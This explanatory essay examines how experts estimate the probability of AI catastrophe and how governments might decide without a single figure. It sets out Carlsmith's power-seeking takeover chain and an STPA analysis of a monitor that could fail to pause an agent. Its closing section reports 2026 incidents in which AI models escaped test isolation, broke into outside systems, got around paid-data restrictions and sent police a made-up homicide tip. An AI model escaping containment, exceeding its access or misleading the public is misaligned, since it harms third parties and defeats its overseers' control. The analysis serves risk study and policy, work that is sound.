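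The other exercise produced much higher probabilities, but its threshold for catastrophe was much lower. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A computer failure that expensive would count. The institute's panel gave a median probability of 1% that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030, even with rapid progress. A journalist could report either result as experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

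The form of a question can affect the answers even more than its content. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, but asking for percentages may equally have raised them, because people rarely use percentages below 1 in daily life. Experts have probably thought about the question before and may be harder to sway, but the tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four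 of which were 5%.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

Some forecasters publish the reasoning behind their estimates. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
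| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some versions in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

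Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%, which requires only small changes to the probabilities of the individual steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%.

When reviewers put their own probabilities on the steps, their overall estimates were much further apart. The philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%, while that of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. The steps did at least show where the two disagreed, which a single "P(doom)" figure cannot do.

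Soares and others think that long chains of steps bias the estimate downwards. Few people feel comfortable giving a step a 98% probability, so each added step tends to shrink the product. Twelve steps at 80% each give 7%, even if every step is in fact close to inevitable. titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to survive several stages, with a 50% chance at each. Silver later acknowledged that 2% was far too low. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as nearly independent, when a candidate strong enough to pass the early ones would probably do well in the later ones too. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith's leaves out people who use AI to cause one on purpose.

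Defenders of the method reply that events with many requirements are less likely. Silver's reasoning would have been right about most of the outsiders who briefly led the polls before Trump. Carlsmith also asked for the probability of each step *given* that the earlier ones had happened, which allows for dependence if people can imagine those steps having happened. I find it more telling that a chain can run in the opposite direction.

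In the 2023 study, the concerned group summarised its view as the belief that many things must go right to avoid extinction. If six safeguards must all hold and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, humanity's probability of survival is 53%. Multiplying probabilities in this way makes whichever outcome the analyst puts at the end of the chain look less likely.

### Why averages can mislead

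Bates, a health economist, objected that Carlsmith's calculation ignores how unsure people are about each step. In 2022 Bates asked 42 people who follow the debate for their own probabilities but, unlike Carlsmith, had them assume that highly capable AI is built. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that humans cannot control. Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 rounds, drawing one person's answer at random for each step. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%.

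A two-step example shows how this happens. Suppose that at each step half of the experts answer 90% and half answer 10%. The average answer at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% a quarter of the time. Three quarters of the results are therefore 9% or less, far below the 25% average. One low answer anywhere in a chain makes the whole product small, however high the other answers are.

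Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. But the 1.6% is not a better estimate of the chance of catastrophe than the ordinary average. In the small case, someone who has no idea which pair of answers is right still faces a 25% chance, because they might be in the 81% world. The simulation also combines one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second, although people who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next. Bates's more useful point is that most of the danger may lie in a minority of possible worlds. If so, research that shows which kind of world we are in would be more valuable than a more precise average. Bates suggested studying whether people could stop a misbehaving AI from taking over.

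### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does. For extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. Even a large dataset may not include events close enough in scale to extinction. titotal extended the trend in a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the death of all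 humanity, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the calculation extends it about ten million times beyond that range, and titotal advises against taking the calculation seriously.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers do something like this for asteroids, because physics connects thousands of recorded small impacts to the rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

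That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record could justify trusting someone's judgement without an explanation, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. They add that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks. For example, a forecaster might know the true probability of every event but never give an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for a common scoring rule to show that this forecaster is worse than a perfect one.

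This last argument depends on pooling all the questions. Someone could instead check only the forecaster's 1% answers. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, that would already be good evidence of exaggeration, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. It still would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates the danger from AI in particular, so a weaker form of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds.

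They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who cite a probability must be able to explain it. Their example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her "P(doom)" was only 15%. They think experts put numbers on vague fears, and officials then take only a vague sense of fear from those numbers.

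Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject all forecasting. They favour predictions of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper on the 339-expert panel.

### What forecasters reply

Forecasters answer that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already predicting, and that numbers make the prediction clearer. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Some news outlets were still predicting that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. The example shows that people can forecast a single event usefully, but it is weak evidence that the same crowd can forecast extinction, because wars have many precedents and troops were visibly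 gathering.

A more damaging reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call it small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. A reader raised this objection in the first comment below their essay. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of it in a note, where they place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That principle concerns who has to justify a policy and is not evidence about the size of the danger. Someone who thinks the burden belongs to those who create a risk could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about forecasting and still support restrictions.

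Their argument is strongest against using a single figure to settle a policy, and much weaker as a reason to ignore the risk. An analyst can avoid relying on a single figure by reporting a lower and an upper bound, as the theory of belief and plausibility does. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader reasonably asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

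A "P(doom)" includes a guess about how companies and governments will respond to the danger, perhaps after reading forecasts of it. More data would not remove the need for this guess. An astronomer can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give very different figures because one has more faith in governments.

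### Newcomers and insiders

The public argument of autumn 2026 was partly about whose opinion should count. Gowers wrote as a newcomer to the subject. He admitted that he had avoided it because he feared what he might have to do if he came to believe the risk was high. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He had asked Gowers to advise a new institute, and Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he should be.

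He describes the debate as layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone, then the standard answers to them, and so on. In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and he later realised that his arguments had belonged to the first layer. He was too uncertain to try to persuade readers of any particular view. His account suggests a reason to discount quick surveys, since many respondents may never have got past the first layer. But studying the arguments for longer doesn't guarantee agreement, as participants in the 2023 study spent dozens of hours on them and hardly changed their views.

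The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public. By his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the idea that a machine might end the world flatters the people who make it. He complains that journalists reported Hubinger's figure without asking what it was based on, because they assumed that the people who build AI must know best. He objects to the framing more than to the probability, and some religious critics share this objection.

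Ball is right that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. The tournament gives some support to his suspicion of insiders, since the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and no more accurate overall. His claim about where warnings of extinction come from is less convincing. As he notes, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were giving such warnings years ago, and neither worked for an AI company. Hinton left Google to speak more freely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which would hurt the industry's business. Even if companies did profit from the warnings, the warnings could still be true.

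### Opinion and measurement

Published probabilities of extinction from AI are evidence of expert opinion, not measurements of how often AI would destroy humanity. Experts are divided, and some are very worried. Accident rates calculated for the world's reactors differed by a factor of less than three, while estimates of extinction from AI differ by factors of hundreds or millions, and there are no accidents to count. The estimates depend on who answers, what counts as a catastrophe and, at least among the public, whether the question asks for a percentage or odds.

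Opinions can still matter to decisions. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates of about one in a thousand worryingly high. In the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI.

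## Can decisions be made rigorously without a single probability?

A government can decide whether to restrict AI without first turning expert opinion into one percentage. Analysts have several methods that don't require a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends one that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It separates how strongly the evidence supports a claim from how much the evidence leaves open.

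Lohn explains "Belief" and "Plausibility" with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might reasonably answer 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three unseen sides, and it would disappear if you saw them.

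An expert on AI can answer in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything except N. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence on each side and leaves the ignorance out:

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can then give the same probability and mean very different things.

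| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the top answer thinks the evidence is complete and the rest is chance. More research would not help, so a policymaker who trusts this expert should decide now which safeguards are worth funding given a one-in-four chance. The bottom answer comes from someone who knows almost nothing, which gives a policymaker reason to fund research and avoid irreversible steps. Lohn therefore wants officials to ask, whenever they request a probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

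The three numbers do not determine a probability until the analyst decides how to treat the ignorance. Lohn suggests that some people who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which is some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and the rest ignorance. The formula turns this into a probability of 100%, while splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 62.5%.

### Combining experts who disagree

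Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn combines their estimates, and the result depends on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst uses.

| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
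| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with separate evidence. If neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, their separate reasons to expect one reinforce each other, and Belief rises to 32%. If both have strong evidence against it, Belief falls below either expert's figure. In this second case, the two rules differ in how they treat contradictions between one expert's evidence for a catastrophe and the other's evidence against it. These contradictions make up 29% of the total (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2). Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards them and scales up what remains. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts them as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like averaging, is for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

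Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts contradict each other almost completely, a problem made famous by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a hypothetical version, one expert is 99% certain that AI will transform the economy safely, another is 99% certain that AI progress will stall, and each gives the remaining 1% to extinction. Extinction is the only outcome that both allow, so after the analyst discards the contradictions, the combined Belief in extinction is 100%, even though both experts thought it very unlikely. If each expert had moved just 2 percentage points from their favoured outcome to ignorance, the combined Belief in extinction would have been about 1.3%.

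Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at stating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities because they have had less practice. His case rests more on clearer communication than on accuracy, and it is strongest for individual experts' answers. For instance, the 250-fold disagreement between sceptics and concerned experts could in principle come from different views of the evidence against a catastrophe, and the extra questions would show whether it does. But merging everyone's answers brings back the problem of a single figure that depends on hidden assumptions.

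### Does acting require betting odds?

Many statisticians and economists think that people cannot avoid using probabilities, even if they don't call them that. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) sets out their case. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. For example, New Yorkers who say that nobody can put odds on a subway attack tomorrow would still stay at home if they thought one was likely.

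A related argument is that people who ignore the rules of probability can be made to lose money. Suppose Carla will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she will get back $1 either way. If she is willing to either buy or sell at her prices, they must add up to $1 for her to avoid a guaranteed loss.

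Carla could also refuse most bets. With the half-seen die, she might pay up to 1/6 of a dollar for a ticket on a star and up to 2/6 for a ticket on a blank. No combination of bets she accepts would then guarantee her a loss, even though she hasn't settled on a single probability for either outcome. Phillips-Robins replies that people can't avoid decisions the way they can decline bets. For example, if a regulator puts off a ruling on an AI model, the delay either allows or blocks its release, depending on the law.

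This reply is right about decisions, but a decision shows only whether someone is treating the probability as above or below some threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A regulator who requires it is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. If all the credible estimates lie between 1% and 30%, the regulator can require the safeguard without choosing among them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people can at least put limits on what they don't know. It fails when the credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they often do for AI.

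Sunstein also denies that being able to infer probabilities from people's choices shows that they know the odds. An observer could calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, too. The Bayesian argument is a good reason for people to make their choices consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine which of many consistent sets of odds they should use.

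### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Stirling (2010) argues in *Keep it complex* that experts too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He sorts problems by whether people can justify the probabilities and whether they agree on the outcomes. Each of the four combinations calls for different methods.

| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are well founded | *Risk*: calculate probabilities and damage | *Ambiguity*: map how the ranking of options changes with people's values and questions |
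| Probabilities are not well founded | *Uncertainty*: compare scenarios, test assumptions, use decision rules that need no probabilities | *Ignorance*: keep choices reversible and flexible, and pursue several approaches at once |

Stirling was writing about technologies such as genetically modified crops, but AI raises problems of all four kinds. Ransomware attacks on small businesses come closest to risk, since criminals carry out many of them every year. Human extinction is a clear outcome without a well-founded probability, so it belongs under uncertainty. Whether it would be good for AI to do most human work is ambiguous, because people disagree about what they would lose. Harms that nobody has thought of fall under ignorance.

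Stirling's evidence that the usual approach misleads people comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by factors of thousands or more and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many of the studies gave narrow margins of error or none, so a minister who had read only one would have thought the question settled.

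Stirling prefers advice that sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. In multicriteria mapping, for example, each adviser scores the options against their own criteria, and the analyst shows how the rankings differ instead of averaging them. Stirling and his colleagues tried this on genetically modified crops in 1999. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister in charge, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Her reaction is evidence against the common excuse that politicians will accept only a single answer, though it doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions.

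### Three decision rules

Suppose a government has received good advice and must now choose whether to allow a powerful AI system's immediate release, allow a staged release with checks at each stage, or ban it. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. The worst future in this example is a disaster that humanity survives.

| | AI is easy to control | Hard to control, with early warnings | Hard to control, without warning |
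|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −20 | −100 |
| Staged release | 60 | 30 | −40 |
| Ban | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To maximise expected value, officials multiply each score by the probability of that future, add up each row and choose the highest total. An optimist might give the three futures probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Immediate release then scores 72, staged release 50.5 and a ban 10. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, staged release scores highest, with 31 against 24 for immediate release. A pessimist who puts 60% on the worst future, 30% on the middle one and 10% on the best would choose the ban. The rule is useful when people agree on the probabilities, but here they don't, so it mostly leads them to disagree about policy as well.

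Under maximin, officials look only at the worst score in each row and choose the option whose worst score is highest. They would choose the ban, because 10 is higher than −40 and −100. They need no probabilities to do this, but they would make the same choice even if immediate release scored a million in the best future, or if the worst future were nearly impossible.

Sunstein builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner in asking when maximin makes sense. Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The second gamble is the sensible choice because you give up little to avoid being shot. Maximin is much less attractive when caution means giving up a lot, and Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health,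 safety and wealth. A society that spent everything on preventing a few unlikely catastrophes could also have nothing left for very bad events that are almost certain. Sunstein still considers strong protective measures against AI reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued on ethical grounds for giving more weight to the worse forecast.

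Robust decision making means searching for an option that does tolerably well in most futures. If officials consider any score of 20 or more tolerable, staged release meets that standard in two futures, immediate release in one and the ban in none. Staged release also limits regret, the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. Its largest regret is 50, compared with 90 for the ban and 110 for immediate release.

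Analysts use a computer model to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. Then they change the plan and test it again. For staged release, they would look for ways to limit the damage when no warning comes, such as keeping the system off the internet for longer. They would also agree in advance which events should make the government stop the release. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that using several models and involving the public in the analysis could also repair the relationship between experts, officials and citizens.

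The small table shows two weaknesses in the method. If officials lowered the tolerable score from 20 to 10, the ban would pass in all three futures and become the most robust option. Counting futures also weights them, so an analyst who split the worst future into five versions would make staged release fail in five futures out of seven without learning anything new about AI. Robust decision making therefore reduces the need for probabilities, but it still relies on the judgements that probabilities express.

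Researchers have begun to apply this thinking to AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, instead of trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly calls for rules that would work in several plausible futures, and notes that scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, do not include probabilities.

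### The precautionary principle

Some people think that possible extinction calls for a stricter rule than any of these. The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Few people object to the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong forms require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

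Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong form of the principle but limit it to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. They want near-certainty of safety before anyone takes an action with a suspected risk of ruin. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else, including small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would be local.

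Part of their argument is that small risks add up when repeated. If people take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is about 63%. After 50,000 times it is over 99%, even though each risk looks reasonable on its own. This is a serious warning about an industry that releases new models every few months. But ruin becomes certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first release carried a 1 in 10,000 risk and each later one were half as risky as the one before, the total risk could never exceed 1 in 5,000.

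Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions also create risks. If regulators must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they cannot permit a technology, ban it or do anything in between. He thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They notice losses more than missed gains, for example, and tend to assume that nature is benign.

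His objection also applies to maximin. Suppose the table had a fourth column for a deadly epidemic that AI could have helped to contain, with scores of 50 for immediate release, 30 for staged release and −120 for the ban. The ban would then have the lowest worst-case score, so officials following maximin would switch to staged release. They chose the ban earlier only because the table didn't include a future in which banning AI was dangerous.

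Taleb and colleagues offer a partial answer, since on their view an epidemic with survivors is not ruin and so cannot justify risking extinction. They compare the claim that genetically modified crops will prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. They also say their principle would not stop people from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's mistake doesn't spread to others. When a threat is real, they would rather remove its source than add a new intervention with side effects. Applied to AI, that would favour not building a dangerous system over building a second one to restrain it.

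Their answer works if only one option could lead to ruin. With AI, people on both sides say that the other side's policy could. A ban might drive development into secret projects with fewer safeguards, or leave humanity without help against an engineered disease that could kill everyone. If each option has some chance of an infinite loss, the calculation gives infinity for both and cannot rank them. Officials would have to ask which chance is larger, which is a question about probability. Gardiner has the same difficulty when he limits maximin to "realistic" threats, because calling a threat realistic implies that its probability is not negligible.

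### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Expected value has a similar problem with very large numbers, even when they are finite. For example, Gowers would expect a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction to save eight million lives. He must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, because reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would save about 800,000.

His figure counts only people alive today. Suppose humanity's future could contain ten quadrillion people (10¹⁶, an invented number). An institute that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million expected lives, so a donor should fund it ahead of a charity certain to save one million. But no evidence could show whether the institute cut the risk by one in a billion or by one in a trillion, which would save only 10,000 expected lives. The donor's decision depends on a number that nobody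 can check, and anyone who wants the money can win it by assuming a larger future population.

Some people accept the conclusion, and they have a good argument for it. Suppose you could save a million people for certain. Most people would swap that for a 99% chance of saving ten million. They should then swap again, multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number saved by ten each time. After 2,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. People who find that absurd have to say which swap they would refuse, and no single swap looks like the right place to stop.

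Others ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks down to zero. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how an agency groups risks. If a thousand AI systems each have an independent one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, an agency that considers them one at a time could ignore them all, even though the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about one in a thousand. He therefore proposes that agencies not dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cut-off.

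Decision-makers can also cap how much any outcome counts. A cap stops huge imagined populations from dominating the decision, but near the cap, saving ten times as many people would count for barely more.

Phillips-Robins would keep the calculation, but when its result depends on a very low probability of an enormous cost or benefit, he wants agencies to also justify the policy in words. This does not solve the philosophical puzzle, but it deals with the practical danger, because officials would have to explain how the policy reduces the risk and critics could challenge their explanation.

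For society as a whole, AI may not raise this puzzle. A 1% chance of extinction is not tiny, and it means more than 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The puzzle arises when judging how much one grant, law or research institute would change the risk. Gowers's 0.1% is an assumed effect of work that mathematicians have barely begun, and that work could also increase the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system seem ready for release. If the work had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving would fall from eight million lives to about 1.6 million, and at even odds it would be zero.

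## Can consequences that nobody intended be foreseen or counted?

Officials who compare policies across several futures first have to list those futures, and the list will leave out some harms. In his 1936 essay on the "unanticipated consequences" of deliberate action, Robert Merton named five reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions, and each could apply to AI.

| Cause | How it works | Possible AI example |
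|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack the knowledge to foresee an effect | A firm launches a trading agent without knowing how rivals' agents will respond to it |
| Error | People assume that what worked before will work again | A company finds one agent safe and assumes that a team of them will be |
| Pressing interest | People want the immediate result too much to look further | A developer hurries out a model to beat a competitor |
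| Basic values | People feel bound to act, whatever follows | A developer who believes in openness publishes a model that criminals adapt and nobody can recall |
| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes what people do | A forecast that AI will replace radiologists puts students off, and hospitals run short |

More research can reduce ignorance and error. It helps people less when they are in a hurry or feel bound by a principle, because they may never consult it. Self-defeating predictions also make forecasters hard to judge. If a forecast of disaster persuades companies to add safeguards and no disaster follows, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

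In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. When people understood what cars do to air and cities, they had already built their cities around cars. Similarly, an AI company can easily withdraw a model in its first week, but a few years later hospitals may have reorganised their work around it and lost the staff who used to do that work.

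Harm from a technology can sometimes be controlled after it appears. Chemical engineers invented Freon, a refrigerator gas, and developed a replacement after learning that it damaged the ozone layer. Governments signed a treaty on such gases in 1987, as Mitcham notes in *Engineering Existential Risks* (2021). But the damage was gradual and measurable, and engineers could find a substitute. Even then, the change unintentionally caused extra debris to strike the Space Shuttle.

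### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers usually build a fault tree out of parts that can fail. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that any such tree will miss some disasters, because they come from interactions between parts. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts interact in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. He calls it tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake rarely spreads far. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which is why Perrow thought major accidents there were unavoidable.

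Analysts can't solve the problem by listing combinations of parts. With 50 parts, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Some dangerous combinations also include people acting reasonably on bad information, like the operators at Three Mile Island who cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow added that each new safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. An AI agent that can send emails, spend money and call on other agents seems to fit his description well, because it acts in seconds and its effects depend on systems its developer may never have seen.

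Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, where a mistake can also spread within seconds, and found surprisingly few serious accidents. They credited constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory doesn't include an accident rate, so a good safety record can't refute it. The theory is more useful as a warning about incomplete lists of possible failures than as a forecast.

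Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find possible accidents in advance. The analyst looks at how people and machines control each other, and asks how each command could be dangerous even if every part works. For example, an analyst could study a company that lets an AI agent practise tasks on real websites while a monitoring program watches and can pause it.

The analyst first lists losses, the outcomes the company wants to avoid, such as harm to people who rely on those websites. The analyst then identifies hazards, Leveson's term for dangerous states of the whole system. Here the hazard is an agent sending false information to a site the company does not own. The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Engineers set rules for the agent and the monitor, the monitor can pause the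 agent, and both the monitor and the engineers receive a log of the agent's actions.

For every order in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for the order to pause:

| Unsafe control action | Possible result |
|---|---|
| No pause when the agent needs one | The agent sends a false report to a public office |
| A pause that does harm itself | The agent stops halfway through correcting a record |
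| A pause at the wrong time | The agent has already sent the report |
| A pause of the wrong length | The agent starts again before anyone has found the cause |

The last step is to look for causal scenarios for each unsafe action. The monitor might fail to pause the agent because its rules mention payments and deletions but not forms, or because the log records submitting a form as an ordinary click. In both cases every part works as designed. Engineers can fix these problems without knowing how likely they were.

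In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. He found that the method could identify causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Because the agent is hypothetical, there is no accident record to check those causes against.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can't replace fault trees when someone needs a number. Its results also depend on the diagram, which will omit every outside website if the analyst wrongly believes that an agent has no internet access.

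### What AI agents did in 2026

Testers made that mistake about internet access in real tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed an incident in July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

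Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. For example, Claude worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies.

The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up sighting. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

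Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, and the false tip went to spam without reaching investigators. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). A model that measures damage only in deaths or dollars would score this incident at about zero.

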